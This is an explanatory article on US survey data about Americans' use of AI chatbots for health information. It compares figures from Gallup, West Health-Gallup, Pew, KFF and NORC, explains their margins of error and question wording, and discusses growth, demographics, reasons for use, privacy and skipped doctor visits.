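Several news reports gave a time period for the 25% that Gallup's article does not give. In the Associated Press story *Why so many Americans are using AI for health guidance*, Swenson and Sanders (2026) wrote that roughly a quarter of adults had used AI for health "in the past 30 days", and PhillyVoice did the same. The mistake is easy to make because most other figures in Gallup's article do refer to the past 30 days.

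Gallup's published numbers rule out that recent users were 25% of adults. If they were, the 24% of adults who asked about nutrition or exercise would be 96% of recent users, but Gallup reports 59%. The 14% of recent users who skipped a visit would be about 9 million people instead of 14 million. The question about skipped visits would have gone to roughly 1,400 respondents, not 2,407.

The two figures must measure different things, because more people can't have used AI for health in the past month than have ever used it. Neither Gallup's article nor West Health's press release explains the gap or quotes the question behind the 25%, but West Health's description of it refers to "healthcare". The 30-day question listed seven topics, including nutrition and exercise. Someone who had asked for a low-salt recipe might say no to the first question and yes to the second. The list may also have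 reminded people of uses they had forgotten.

Different ideas of what counts as AI could also contribute. If 61% of recent users used a conversational tool, they make up about 24% of all adults, close to the 25%. Some respondents may have thought only of chatbots when they answered the general question, then remembered search summaries when they saw a list of topics. The match between 24% and 25% could also be a coincidence.

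The drop from 25% to 16% is easier to understand because the 25% includes people who have used AI for health only once, and they may not count it among the sources they go to.

### Choosing a figure

A reader who needs a number can work through these steps:

1. **Spell out the claim.** "Americans use AI for health" could mean almost any figure in the first table. "Americans who used a chatbot for health information in the past year" specifies the tool, the topic and the period.

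2. **Find the question.** Pollsters often publish a topline, a document that lists each question with its results. It shows whether people answered yes or no, chose from a list or picked a point on a scale, and whether a headline combines several answers.

3. **Check the base.** Good Morning America reported Pew's 20% for medical advice as a share of adults who use chatbots. Pew's chart says it is a share of all US adults. Since 49% of adults use chatbots, the share among chatbot users is 20/49, or about 41%. Under Good Morning America's reading, only about 10% of adults would use chatbots for medical advice.

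4. **Choose the closest match.** When two surveys fit equally well, a probability-based panel is the better choice. Averaging the surveys is no solution. The eight headline figures average 27%, but that number doesn't correspond to any particular behaviour.

5. **Keep the qualifier.** "At least sometimes", "in the past year" and "for at least one of eight reasons" belong in the same sentence as the number.

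For common questions, the closest matches are:

| Question | Figure to use |
|---|---|
| How many adults turn to AI before any other source? | 8%, YouGov, with the caution due to an opt-in panel |
| How many name AI among the places they go for medical information or advice? | 16%, Gallup |
| How many use chatbots for medical advice? | 20%, Gottfried and colleagues |
| How many use AI for health at least once a month? | 29%, KFF, May 2026 |
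| How many used AI for physical or mental health in the past year? | 32%, KFF, February–March 2026 |
| How many ever use a chatbot for common health tasks, such as understanding a diagnosis? | 34%, Pew Research Center, June 2026 |
| How many used any AI, including search summaries, for any health topic, including diet, in the past 30 days? | About 40%, calculated from the West Health-Gallup survey |

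A comparison between AI and doctors needs both figures from the same survey. Gallup found 16% for AI and 73% for a regular doctor or practice, Pew's October survey found 22% and 85%, and KFF's past-year figures are 32% and 80%. Comparing Pew's 34% from June with Gallup's 73% would make chatbots look almost half as common as doctors, but only because Pew gave people eight chances to say yes to AI and Gallup gave them one chance to name their doctor.

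## Whether use is growing

To measure growth, a pollster has to put the same question to comparable samples at two dates. Surveys about AI and health ask such different questions that arranging their results by date shows nothing about change. Three of the best-known figures happen to form a very neat line:

| Figure | Published | Dates of the survey |
|---|---|---|
| 16%, Gallup | February 2026 | 20–26 November 2025 |
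| 25%, West Health-Gallup | April 2026 | 27 October–22 December 2025 |
| 34%, Pew Research Center | August 2026 | 22–28 June 2026 |

These surveys can't show how much use has grown, although the figures, in order of publication, roughly double in six months, from 16% to 34%. Gallup ran the surveys behind the 16% and the 25% in overlapping weeks, so the 9-point gap between them isn't growth over time. The 34% came from a survey six months after the 25%, and some of that second 9-point rise may be real growth, but the pollster, the panel and the question also changed.

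A different selection of polls would suggest a steep decline in Americans' use of AI for health questions, from Verasight's 52% in June 2025 to KFF's 32% in early 2026 and YouGov's 8% in July 2026.

Even figures from the same pollster can measure different things. KFF's 17% for June 2024 and 29% for May 2026 are comparable, because both are the share who use AI for health at least once a month. Its 32% for February–March 2026 is the share who had used AI for health at all in the past year, so the later 29% doesn't show that use fell.

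### KFF's two readings

The two KFF surveys are also the best evidence of growth. *KFF Health Misinformation Tracking Poll* (Presiado, Montero and colleagues, 2024) reported the 17% from a survey of 2,428 adults on 3–24 June 2024. KFF found 29% in a survey of 2,480 adults on 7–31 May 2026. Each survey has a margin of error of ±3 points, including the design effect.

The two samples were designed almost identically. Both times KFF recruited about four-fifths of its respondents through random postal addresses and the rest through random prepaid phone numbers, and it interviewed people online and by telephone, in English and Spanish. In 2026 it paid most respondents $15 instead of $10 and also weighted the results by how people recalled voting in 2024. Neither change is likely to affect a figure about AI by much.

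It is slightly less certain that the wording stayed the same. KFF prints both years' results under one question, about "artificial intelligence (AI) tools or chatbots", with no footnote about a change. But Presiado and colleagues mention only "AI chatbots". If KFF added "tools" later, a few people may have said yes in 2026 because they were thinking of something other than a chatbot.

The full answers show where the growth happened:

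| How often adults use AI for health information and advice | June 2024 | May 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Every day | 6% | 7% |
| At least once a week | 7% | 13% |
| At least once a month | 4% | 9% |
| Occasionally | 19% | 31% |
| Never | 63% | 41% |

The share reporting any use rose from about 36% to about 60%, but daily use hardly moved. The biggest changes were a 22-point fall in "never" and a 12-point rise in "occasionally", which means much of the growth came from people who ask AI about their health now and then. Use at least monthly rose from 17% to 29%, an increase of about 70%, which KFF described as having "nearly doubled".

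### Testing the change

Because different people answered in 2024 and 2026, the formula for a change needs no term for overlap:

margin for the change = 1.96 × √(p₁(1 − p₁)/n₁ + p₂(1 − p₂)/n₂) × √(design effect)

The calculation has three steps:

1. With p₁ = 0.17, n₁ = 2,428, p₂ = 0.29 and n₂ = 2,480, and no design effect, the margin is ±2.3 points.
2. KFF's published ±3 points, against ±2.0 for a simple random sample of about 2,450 people, implies a design effect of about 2.3.
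3. Multiplying 2.3 points by the square root of that design effect gives ±3.5 points.

The rise is 12 points, give or take 3.5, so chance in who was sampled can't plausibly explain it. Before rounding, KFF's "±3" could be as much as ±3.5, and the two shares could be as little as 11 points apart, but the rise would still be at least about 7 points.

It is clearer that use grew than by how much. By the same method, the data fit any increase from about 45% to 100%, so "nearly doubled" is towards the upper end. The 1-point rise in daily use has a margin of error of about ±2 points, so daily use may not have risen at all.

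The two surveys' ranges, 14% to 20% in 2024 and 26% to 32% in 2026, don't overlap. Some readers use overlap as a shortcut for judging whether a change is significant, but it is too strict for smaller changes. Two margins of ±3 points combine to about ±4.2, not ±6, because two samples are seldom both off by the full margin in opposite directions. A 5-point change could therefore be statistically significant even though the ranges overlap.

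Two readings also can't show when the growth happened. It averaged half a percentage point per month over 23 months, but most of it could have come in a few of those months.

### Pew's figures on chatbots in general

Pew Research Center's *About half of U.S. adults now use AI chatbots* (2026) shows that the share of U.S. adults who use chatbots rose from 33% in August 2024 to 49% in February 2026. These figures cover use for any purpose, so someone who starts using ChatGPT to write emails adds to the share even if they never ask about a symptom.

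Pew also changed the question, as it explains in a footnote. In 2024 it asked "Have you *ever used*" a chatbot, and in 2026 "Do you *ever use*" one. Someone who tried ChatGPT once and gave up would say yes to the first and probably no to the second, so the new wording should lower the figure. A second change should raise the figure. In 2024 Pew asked only people who had heard at least a little about chatbots and counted the other 28% of adults as non-users, but in 2026 it asked everyone. Some people who say they have heard nothing about "AI chatbots" may still use one under a brand name.

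The first effect is probably larger, in which case real growth was more than 16 points, but Pew Research Center never tested the two wordings side by side. ABC News' *Americans are increasingly using AI bots* (2026) reported that 49% "have used" chatbots "before", up from 33%, which applies the old wording to the new result and hides the change in wording. Pew's 51% from June 2026 is too close to 49% to show further growth, since samples of these sizes can easily differ by 2 points by chance.

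A cleaner series concerns ChatGPT alone. Pew Research Center (2026) lists three surveys with the question "Have you ever used ChatGPT?":

| Dates | Have used ChatGPT | Had heard nothing at all about it |
|---|---|---|
| 17–23 July 2023 | 18% | 27% |
| 7 February–11 March 2024 | 23% | 34% |
| 24 February–2 March 2025 | 34% | 20% |

In February 2026, 44% said they use it, but they were answering a new question about several chatbots. Gottfried and colleagues mark the change of question with a dotted line in their chart. This is good practice, but the line could easily be left out when someone redraws the chart.

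The last column shows that even a well-run series can move by several points for reasons other than real change. The share who had heard nothing about ChatGPT rose by 7 points before falling by 14. It should only fall, because people don't normally stop having heard of something.

The size of the increase also depends on the starting date. Pew has asked five times how often people interact with AI of any kind. The share who answered "several times a day" or "almost constantly" was 28% in December 2022, 22% in February 2024, 27% in August 2024, 31% in June 2025 and 36% in February 2026. By February 2026, the share had risen 8 points since December 2022 but 14 points since February 2024.

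### NORC's comparison over one year

NORC, a research organisation at the University of Chicago, has a more recent comparison of AI use for health information. *AI Is Changing How Americans Access Health Information* (Burke-Garcia, 2025) found that 27% of adults had used AI at least once for this purpose. NORC surveyed 1,096 members of its probability-based panel on 9–13 October 2025, with a margin of error of ±4.1 points. Its follow-up, *One Year Later, Use of AI for Health Information Jumps*, reports that use has increased since then, most among adults 45 and older and among first-time users.

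Based on the first survey's margin of error, the overall share would have had to reach about 33% in the second survey before chance became an unlikely explanation for a "jump". This assumes the second sample was about as large as the first.

A difference in growth between age groups has to be much larger to be detectable. If adults 45 and older made up half of each sample, the change in their use would have a margin of error of about ±7 points. To show that their use grew more than younger adults' use, the two changes would have to differ by about 10 points.

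The pattern is still plausible. Adults 60 and older were less likely than younger adults to have used AI for health in 2025, so their use had more room to grow. Burke-Garcia also found that nearly three in ten adults 45 and older said they might use it in the future, and some of them may have done so since.

An "ever used" figure can rise only when people use a chatbot for the first time or, slowly, as one generation replaces another. Someone who went from asking one health question a year to one a day would count the same in both NORC surveys, but KFF's question about frequency would show the increase.

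Another repeated survey seems to show faster growth. According to Particle.news' *One in Three Americans Now Use AI Chatbots for Health*, the digital health firm Rock Health found that 32% of adults had used a chatbot for health information in December 2025, up from 16% a year earlier. This is a news aggregator's summary, so it deserves less weight than KFF's results, whose questions and samples are published. Rock Health's 16% is also easy to confuse with Gallup's, but it comes from a different question asked almost a year before Gallup's.

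### After Gallup's survey

Gallup does not appear to have repeated its November 2025 question, so the 16% figure alone can't show whether use is growing. To be comparable, a repeat would need to use the same list of sources in the same format. If each survey had 1,000 respondents and a design effect of 2.6, the new figure would have to be about 22% or higher to show growth. With 5,000 respondents in each, 19% would be enough.

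If the 16% has risen at the average pace in KFF's surveys, half a point per month, it would be about 22% by December 2026. Gallup and KFF asked different questions and the pace may have changed, so this estimate is too rough to publish in place of the 16%. It is still a reason to give the survey's date beside that figure.

One reason to expect change is that companies launched health chatbots soon after the survey. These include Claude for Healthcare and Amazon One Medical's Health AI assistant (TechTarget), and ChatGPT Health (Medical Economics, 2026). The companies promote them as personalised tools that can draw on a user's medical records and explain laboratory results.

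No published series isolates the effect of these products. KFF measured use about a year and a half before the launches and again after them, but use may have been growing all along. In its February–March survey, KFF found that 13% of adults had at some point entered personal medical information into an AI tool. There is no earlier figure for comparison, so it is unclear whether the launches encouraged people to do this.

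### Why company counts don't fit beside survey shares

Company counts of weekly users or messages don't measure a share of US adults, though they look more reliable than survey results because companies can count use directly.

Suppose a company announces that 300 million users ask its chatbot about health every week. That equals 113% of the roughly 265 million US adults, an impossible share, because the company has counted users all over the world. The true share depends almost entirely on how many of those users are in the United States, which the company didn't report. If 10% are, they equal 11% of US adults, and if 25% are, they equal 28%.

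Even a count limited to the United States would need adjusting. Companies count accounts rather than people, and one person may have two accounts while a couple shares one. Some users are under 18. Adding up several companies' totals would count anyone who uses both ChatGPT and Gemini twice. A company also has to decide which conversations are about health, usually by having software sort them, and the software may include a question about protein powder that the person asking wouldn't consider medical. A count for a dedicated health product would leave out everyone who asks an ordinary chatbot medical questions.

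Message counts are an even less reliable measure of how many people use chatbots. A hundred million messages could come from 100 million people sending one each or from 5 million sending 20 each. If existing users start asking more questions in a row, the total can double without any new users.

A company's count can show whether use of its own product is growing, if the company uses the same definition and period each time. It can't show whether more Americans are using AI for health, because the new users may have come from a competitor.

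### A comparison from the early web

An older Gallup series covers the years when health websites spread. Gallup's *Most Americans Take Doctor's Advice Without Second Opinion* describes a telephone survey of 511 adults on 4–7 November 2010. Gallup asked whether people usually feel confident in their doctor's advice or usually feel they need to get a second opinion or do their own research. Seventy percent said they usually feel confident. The share was 85% among those 65 and older and 65% among those under 50.

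Gallup had asked the same question eight years earlier and described confidence as "up slightly", despite doctors' complaints about patients who spent hours checking their advice online. The 2010 survey alone had a margin of error of ±5 points, so a slight rise could easily be chance. It is safer to conclude that confidence did not fall much while health information on the web multiplied. The 70% also can't be compared with Gallup's 73% from 2025 to show a trend, because the 73% includes everyone who goes to a regular doctor or practice, even those who then look up what the doctor said.

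## Who turns to chatbots, and why

Gallup's eleven percentages show how many adults use each source, but not which sources they combine. To find that out, Gallup sorted the respondents to its November 2025 survey into four groups. Most of the people who named AI are in two of those groups.

### Gallup's four groups

| Gallup's name for the group | Share of adults | Where they go for medical advice | Who they tend to be |
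|---|---|---|---|
| Primary Care Doctor Reliant | 30% | Their own doctor, with limited use of other medical authorities | The oldest group, and the most likely to report a serious medical condition |
| Low Engagement Medical Reliant | 11% | Walk-in clinics, emergency rooms, established medical websites or medical professionals they know, but no doctor of their own | Younger and more male than the others, with the lowest income, the fewest college graduates and the fewest serious health problems |
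| Health Media Oriented | 29% | Doctors and authoritative websites, plus books, podcasts, health news and social media | The most female group, and slightly more likely than the first two to be college educated |
| Health Self-Navigator | 25% | Doctors and authoritative websites, plus non-medical friends and family, other medical websites and AI chatbots | Younger, and more likely than the first two to be college educated |

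The remaining 5% named no source at all.

Gallup describes the groups' age, sex and education without giving figures. A group that "skews younger" could have a share of young adults 3 or 30 percentage points higher than the others. Gallup mentions income only for the low-engagement group, so its article doesn't show whether self-navigators are rich or poor.

### Where the 16 points come from

TechTarget reports how many people in two of the groups named AI: 39% of self-navigators and 16% of the health-media group. Multiplying each figure by the size of the group shows how much it contributes to the national 16%:

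| Group | Share of adults | Share of the group naming AI | Contribution to the 16% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-navigators | 25% | 39% | 9.8 points |
| Health-media group | 29% | 16% | 4.6 points |
| The two groups that rely on medical authorities | 41% | About 4%, by subtraction | 1.6 points |
| People who named no source | 5% | 0% | 0 points |

The first two groups account for 14.4 of the 16 percentage points, so about nine in ten people who named AI belong to one of them. Because all the figures are rounded, the share could be anywhere from 84% to 96%.

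Only about 27% of the people in these two groups named AI (14.4 out of 54), so it would be a mistake to describe the groups as AI users. Even among self-navigators, 61% did not name it. Self-navigators more often named non-medical friends and family (51%) and unaffiliated websites (49%), and 74% consult a doctor or other medical professional.

AI use is less concentrated in one group than the use of some other sources. In the health-media group, 51% read books about health, which accounts for 14.8 of the 17 percentage points for books nationally. By the same calculation, that group accounts for 10.7 of the 12 points for TV news and 8.7 of the 10 for podcasts. About 61% of AI users are self-navigators, and 29% are in the health-media group.

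### How ticked boxes become groups

If respondents can name or not name each of eleven sources, there are 2¹¹, or 2,048, possible combinations. A table of all of them would be too long to interpret, and in a survey of a few thousand people most of its rows would be empty or nearly so. Pollsters therefore use software to look for a small number of typical patterns.

Gallup says only that it used "a statistical analysis". One common method for yes-or-no data is latent class analysis, which Sorgente, Caliciuri and colleagues (2025), in *A systematic review of latent class analysis in psychology*, describe as a way to identify unobserved classes of people. The method assumes that a few hidden groups lie behind the answers, and that each group has its own rate of ticking each box. It usually works like this:

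1. The analyst chooses a number of groups, such as four.
2. The software starts with rough guesses about how large each group is and how often its members tick each box.
3. For every respondent, it calculates the probability of belonging to each group, given the boxes that person ticked.
4. It uses those probabilities to improve the guesses, then repeats steps 3 and 4 until the numbers stop changing.
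5. The analyst tries other numbers of groups, compares how well they fit the data, chooses one and gives the groups names.

*Identifying subgroups of teacher burnout in elementary and secondary schools* explains that the aim is to find the fewest classes that account for the patterns, and that each person belongs to a class only with some probability.

Gallup's figures can illustrate this. Suppose all we know about a woman is that she named AI. She is about twice as likely to be a self-navigator as a member of the health-media group, because those groups contribute 9.8 and 4.6 points. Now suppose she also named books. Since the health-media group accounts for 14.8 of the 17 points for books, at most about 9% of self-navigators can have named them. The relative odds become:

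- health-media group: 0.29 × 0.16 × 0.51 = 0.024
- self-navigators: 0.25 × 0.39 × 0.09 = 0.009

One more tick raises her chance of belonging to the health-media group to about 73%. If Gallup used a method like this and put her in that group, it would misclassify roughly one in four women who gave the same two answers.

The number of groups also depends partly on judgment. *Beyond one-size-fits-all evidence*, an article about using such methods in clinical research, warns that the statistical criteria for choosing the number don't always agree and that another sample may not produce the same groups. It recommends treating the groups as "useful summaries of heterogeneity" rather than fixed labels. Gallup might have found three or five groups if it had used a different list of sources.

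The claim that self-navigators are the most likely to use AI is also partly circular, because Gallup formed the groups from the sources people named, and AI was one of those sources. People who name AI also tend to name non-medical friends and unaffiliated websites, and that finding is not built into the grouping. Gallup suggests that these sources appeal to people who want personalised information, but its article reports no survey answers about motives.

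### Age, education, income and ethnicity

Because most self-navigators don't use AI, their profile is a poor guide to the people who do. Pew's June 2026 survey gives direct figures. Pew Research Center calls the 34% of adults who gave at least one of its eight health reasons "chatbot health users". Each percentage below is a share of all adults in that group, including those who never use chatbots:

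| Adults | Chatbot health users |
|---|---|
| All | 34% |
| Aged 18–29 | 44% |
| Aged 30–49 | 40% |
| Aged 50–64 | 32% |
| Aged 65 and older | 17% |
| Four-year college degree or more | 44% |
| Some college | 34% |
| High school or less | 23% |
| Upper income | 48% |
| Middle income | 33% |
| Lower income | 28% |
| Asian (English speakers only) | 56% |
| Hispanic | 39% |
| Black | 35% |
| White | 29% |

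Young adults have a high rate of use, but about a third of the people who use chatbots for health are 50 or older. People that age make up a little under half of US adults, and about a quarter of them use chatbots this way. A clinician who assumes that only patients in their twenties have asked ChatGPT about their symptoms will miss many other patients who have.

Men and women are about equally likely to get health information from chatbots. In Pew's October 2025 survey, 60% of men and 59% of women said they never do, according to Pasquini and colleagues.

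Pew says the demographic patterns for health resemble those for chatbot use in general, so much of the table may reflect who uses chatbots. Health use differs more by attitude to AI than by most of the demographic categories. Among adults who feel more excited than concerned about the growing use of AI, 60% are chatbot health users, compared with 21% of those who feel more concerned. This doesn't show that excitement leads to use, since people may become more positive about chatbots after finding them useful.

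The size of the education gap depends on the question, just as the overall figure does. In October, 29% of adults with a postgraduate degree and 19% of those with a high school education or less got health information from chatbots at least sometimes, a gap of 10 points. In June, the gap between college graduates and those with a high school education or less was 21 points. The two surveys don't show that the gap doubled, because the October figures leave out people who rarely use chatbots for health and the top education category was different.

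### Mental health and insurance

Differences between groups are larger for mental health. KFF asked in February–March 2026 who had used AI in the past year for information or advice about their mental health or emotional wellbeing. The base is again all adults in each group:

| Adults | Used AI for mental health in the past year |
|---|---|
| All | 16% |
| Aged 18–29 | 28% |
| Aged 30–49 | 18% |
| Aged 50 and older | 8% |
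| Uninsured | 30% |
| Insured | 14% |
| Black | 21% |
| Hispanic | 19% |
| White | 12% |

The age gap was smaller for physical health, for which 36% of adults under 30 had used AI, compared with 29% of all adults. KFF found no difference by race or insurance.

Pew did find a difference by insurance status when it asked about health information in general. In its October survey, 32% of uninsured adults and 21% of insured adults said they got such information from chatbots at least sometimes. Pasquini and colleagues report that uninsured people were still more likely to do so after accounting for age, income and other factors.

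These results may not conflict. Pew's question could include mental health, for which KFF also found an insurance gap. Pew had 445 uninsured respondents, while KFF interviewed only 1,343 people in total and doesn't report how many were uninsured. If about 100 were, the margin of error for results among them would be roughly ±10 points, so KFF could easily have missed a gap the size of Pew's.

KFF points out that younger adults and Hispanic adults are more likely to be uninsured, so some of the 16-point insurance gap for mental health could be due to age. Its published figures don't separate age from insurance.

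### What people ask about

Three surveys break health use down by topic. The table converts their results to shares of users, by dividing Pew's and KFF's shares of all adults by the share who are users:

| Topic or purpose | West Health-Gallup: used AI for health in the past 30 days | Pew: chatbot health users | KFF: used AI for physical health in the past year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Symptoms | 58% | 74% | 93%, including general information about conditions |
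| Nutrition or exercise | 59% | Not asked | Not reported |
| Medication side effects | 46% | Not asked | Not reported |
| Test results or other medical information | 44% | 59%, lab results only | 66%, including diagnoses |
| A diagnosis | 38% | 65%, a doctor's diagnosis | Included in the row above |
| Treatments | Not reported | 65% | 66% |
| Deciding whether to seek care | Not reported | 44% | 55% |

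Asking about symptoms is the most common use, or close to it, in every survey. Many people also use chatbots to understand something a doctor or laboratory has already told them, which is different from asking for a diagnosis.

The West Health-Gallup percentages are lower partly because they cover only one month and because their base includes people who asked only about diet or exercise.

Mental health is a common topic too. In KFF's survey, 16% of adults had asked AI about it in the past year, half of the 32% who had used AI for health. Of all adults, 11% had looked up symptoms or general information about a mental health condition, 11% had asked for advice or coping skills, 10% had compared treatments, and 7% had asked for help deciding whether to seek professional care. Nine percent, more than half of those who had used AI for mental health, had talked through personal concerns as they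 might with a companion.

Pew found that 22% of all adults give low cost as a reason for using chatbots for health. That is 43% of adults who use chatbots for anything (51% of all adults) and 65% of those who use them for health. Salud America!'s *Chatbot Diagnosis* makes low cost sound like a minor attraction because it applies the 22% to the wrong group, reporting that "about 22% of AI chatbot users" turn to chatbots because they are cheap or free.

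### The reasons people give

The West Health-Gallup survey has the longest list of reasons. It asked recent AI health users to answer yes or no to each:

| Reason for using AI | Share of recent AI health users |
|---|---|
| Wanted answers quickly | 73% |
| Wanted additional information | 73% |
| Were curious about what AI would say | 70% |
| Prefer to research on their own before seeing a doctor | 59% |
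| Prefer to research on their own after seeing a doctor | 56% |
| Wanted help outside normal business hours | 43% |
| Didn't want to pay for a doctor's visit | 28% |
| Didn't have time to make an appointment | 22% |
| Had felt dismissed or ignored by a provider in the past | 21% |
| Were too embarrassed to talk to a person | 19% |
| Couldn't access a doctor or provider | 16% |
| Were unable to pay for a doctor's visit | 14% |

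The figures for research, dismissal, access and inability to pay come from Raynes and Maese. The others come from West Health-Gallup's online data explorer, so they may be slightly high.

Users said yes to about five reasons each on average, and Gallup didn't ask which mattered most. Someone who couldn't pay for a visit may also have been curious and in a hurry. So the 14% doesn't mean that cost accounts for 14% of use, or that these people wouldn't have used AI if they could have paid for a visit.

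KFF asked the 32% of adults who had used AI for physical or mental health in the past year whether each of several reasons was a major reason, a minor reason or not a reason. Major reasons included wanting quick or immediate information or support (65%), wanting to look something up before deciding whether to see a provider (41%), feeling more comfortable looking up health topics privately (36%), and getting test results before they could discuss them with a provider (28%).

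Fewer people cited difficulty getting care. Nineteen percent gave the cost of seeing a provider as a major reason, and 18% said they had no regular provider or couldn't get an appointment. Some people turn to social media for the same reasons. In a KFF survey, 17% of people who use social media for health cited lack of a regular provider or cost as a major reason.

Privacy can also mean several things. In the West Health-Gallup survey, 19% said they were too embarrassed to talk to a person. In Pew's June survey, 18% of all adults, or 53% of chatbot health users, had used chatbots for information they were uncomfortable talking about. "Too embarrassed" is stronger than "uncomfortable", and Pew asked about any use, not just the past 30 days.

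Younger users more often say they use AI to prepare for a doctor's visit or to manage without one. Among people who recently used AI for health, 69% of those under 30 use it for research before seeing a doctor, compared with 43% of those 65 and older. In KFF's survey, 38% of users under 30 said that not having a provider or an appointment was a major reason for using AI, compared with 6% of users 50 and older. Cost was a major reason for 29% of the younger group and 12% of the older group. These reasons don't show whether users later saw a doctor.

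### Why income seems to point both ways

Pew found that 48% of upper-income adults use chatbots for health, compared with 28% of lower-income adults. But poorer users are far more likely to say they turned to AI because of cost. Among recent AI health users, 32% of those in households earning less than $24,000 a year said they had been unable to pay for a doctor's visit, compared with 2% of those in households earning $180,000 or more.

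Both can be true because the percentages are of different groups. Pew's are the percentages of adults in an income group who use chatbots for health, while the others are the percentages of those users who gave each reason for doing so.

Combined, the surveys suggest that fewer lower-income than upper-income adults use chatbots for health, but more of them cite an inability to pay for a visit. As a rough estimate, 48 of every 100 upper-income adults use chatbots for health, and about one of those 48 (2%) couldn't pay for a visit. Of every 100 lower-income adults, 28 use chatbots for health, and about nine of those 28 (32%) couldn't pay.

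The income brackets don't match exactly. Pew adjusts income for household size and local prices, and its October report defined "lower income" as less than about $51,900 for a household of three. But the result doesn't depend much on the West Health-Gallup cut-off. KFF also got 32% when it asked users with household incomes below $40,000 whether being unable to afford a provider was a major reason.

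The difference between 32% and 2% is also unlikely to be due to chance, although Raynes and Maese don't give the number of respondents in each bracket. Even with only 100 people in each and a design effect of 2.6, the margin of error for the 30-point gap would be about ±15 points.

Low cost alone can't explain who uses chatbots for health. Social media is also free, but lower-income adults are the ones more likely to use it for health information. In Pew's October survey, about 42% of them did so at least sometimes, compared with 30% of upper-income adults. Better-off people may use chatbots more because they are more familiar with them from work or study. They also find them more convenient. Among people who ever get health information from chatbots, 67% of those with upper incomes said it was extremely or very convenient to get, compared with 38% of those with lower incomes.

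Cost affects many more people than those who cite it as a reason for using AI. West Health reported in *One in Three Americans Skip Needed Healthcare* (December 2026) that 33% of the nearly 22,000 adults it surveyed with Gallup said that they or someone in their household had gone without needed care in the past three months because they couldn't afford it. The share was 61% among uninsured adults and 30% among those with employer insurance.

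The headline of Gallup's own article, *Healthcare Costs Force One in Three Americans to Skip Needed Care* (Maese, 2026), leaves out the word "household", which makes it sound as if a third of adults had skipped care themselves. If one partner in a couple skips an appointment, both can truthfully answer yes, so the share of individuals who went without care must be lower than 33%, unless hardly anyone answered yes only because someone else in the household had skipped care.

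Together with the AI survey, this suggests that most people affected by cost don't turn to AI for that reason. Fourteen percent of recent AI health users were unable to pay for a visit. Raynes and Maese put 14% of these users at about 14 million people, which is roughly 5% of all adults. Even if all of them lived in households that had skipped care, they would be a small minority of the 33%. The comparison is approximate because one survey covers 30 days in late 2025 and the other covers three months in 2026.

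The December survey asked about skipping care because of cost. It doesn't show that AI caused anyone to skip care or that people who skipped care asked a chatbot instead.

### Medical records and privacy

KFF found that 41% of people who had used AI for health in the past year had uploaded personal medical information, such as test results or doctor's notes. People who had used AI for health were 32% of adults, so those who had uploaded information were 13% of all adults, or about 34 million people. The 41% figure has a margin of error of ±6 points because it is based on 458 respondents.

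KFF also says the same people "entered" medical information, which could mean typing in a cholesterol reading or uploading a whole report, so the 13% is not a count of people who handed over their medical records.

Among all adults under 30, 19% had entered such information. At least 36% of that age group had used AI for health, so at most about half of those users had entered it. The figure for young adults may be higher mostly because they use AI more, not because they are less careful with their data.

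The new health chatbots are likely to make sharing easier because they typically let users connect their medical records, according to the trade publication Healthcare Dive.

In KFF's survey, 77% of adults were very or somewhat concerned about the privacy of medical information given to AI tools. Among those who had entered their own information, 65% were very or somewhat concerned, but only a quarter were very concerned. Pew asked people who use chatbots for health information how comfortable they would be sharing personal health information with one, and 29% said extremely or very comfortable, 42% somewhat, and 26% not too or not at all.

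The 77% may have little to do with AI itself. In another poll, KFF found that 75% of adults were concerned about the privacy of their information in a health app run by a private technology company, compared with 52% for an app run by a hospital or other healthcare provider. People seem to care at least as much about who holds the data as about the technology.

US law makes a similar distinction. The main federal health-privacy law, the Health Insurance Portability and Accountability Act (HIPAA), applies to health insurers, most healthcare providers and companies that handle records for them. It generally doesn't apply to a chatbot that people use on their own. If a patient downloads a lab report from a hospital and pastes it into a general chatbot, HIPAA still protects the hospital's copy but usually not the one the chatbot company receives. HIPAA may cover a chatbot that a hospital provides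 to its patients.

Other rules can apply to consumer chatbots, including federal law against deceptive business practices and some states' laws on health data. But *AI is reshaping how some Americans get health information*, from the public policy organisation Texas 2036, says of privacy that there is "no comprehensive regulatory framework". Much therefore depends on each company's terms. KFF notes that AI companies commonly train chatbots on users' conversations, but that some have promised not to do this with conversations in their health tools. Someone who pastes a lab report into such a company's ordinary chatbot may not get that protection.

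## Whether chatbots replace visits to doctors

Gallup's 16% would include both people who ask a chatbot questions to prepare for an appointment and people who ask one instead of making an appointment. Comparing that figure with the 73% who go to a regular doctor or practice doesn't show how common either behaviour is, because anywhere from none to all of the chatbot users could be among the 73%.

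### The overlap among self-navigators

Gallup's four groups narrow the range a little. Among the Health Self-Navigators, the group most likely to use AI, 39% said they use AI and 74% said they consult a doctor or other medical professional. Those shares add up to 113%, so at least 13% of the group, or a third of its AI users, must do both.

Among self-navigators who use AI, the share who also consult a professional is probably much higher than a third. It would be that low only if every self-navigator who doesn't consult a professional used AI. If the two habits were unrelated, the share would be 74%. Self-navigators are a quarter of adults, and at least 13% of them use both. That is about 3% of all adults, so at least a fifth of the 16% who get medical advice from AI also consult a professional. Gallup could give an exact figure by counting how many of the AI users it surveyed also named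 a doctor.

Even an exact figure would not show whether chatbots replace visits to doctors. A woman might see her doctor every spring but ask ChatGPT about a rash in July instead of booking an appointment. She would name both as sources of medical advice, even though ChatGPT replaced one of her visits.

The Associated Press story on the West Health-Gallup survey concludes that AI "hasn't stopped people from seeking professional medical care". It cites KFF's finding that about 80% of adults sought health information from a professional in the past year, and a similar finding from Pew. But each comes from a single survey, so neither can show whether people consult professionals less often than before.

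### The 14% who skipped a visit

West Health and Gallup asked adults who had used AI for health in the past 30 days whether, in that time, they had not gone to see a provider they "otherwise would have seen" because of AI's answers. Fourteen percent said yes. Raynes and Maese project this to 14 million of about 100 million recent users, or roughly 5% of all adults.

With 2,407 respondents and the survey's design effect of 2.6, the 14% has a margin of error of about ±2 points, which gives a range of roughly 12 to 16 million people. Someone who skipped three appointments counts once. Multiplying by 12 wouldn't give a yearly total, because the same people may skip visits in several months. In the same survey, 14% of recent users said they turned to AI because they were unable to pay for a visit. The two results are easy to confuse, but they may describe mostly different people.

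West Health says in its press release that 84% of recent users "still saw a healthcare provider", but these are probably the people who answered no when asked whether they had skipped a visit. The 84% and the 14% who answered yes add up to 98%, and people who left the question blank could account for the rest. It is hard to believe that 84% saw a provider in the same 30 days, because KFF found that 80% of adults sought information from a professional in a whole year.

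The 84% may include everyone who had no reason to see a provider that month, such as a healthy man who asked for a meal plan. A safer wording is that 84% did not report skipping a visit because of AI.

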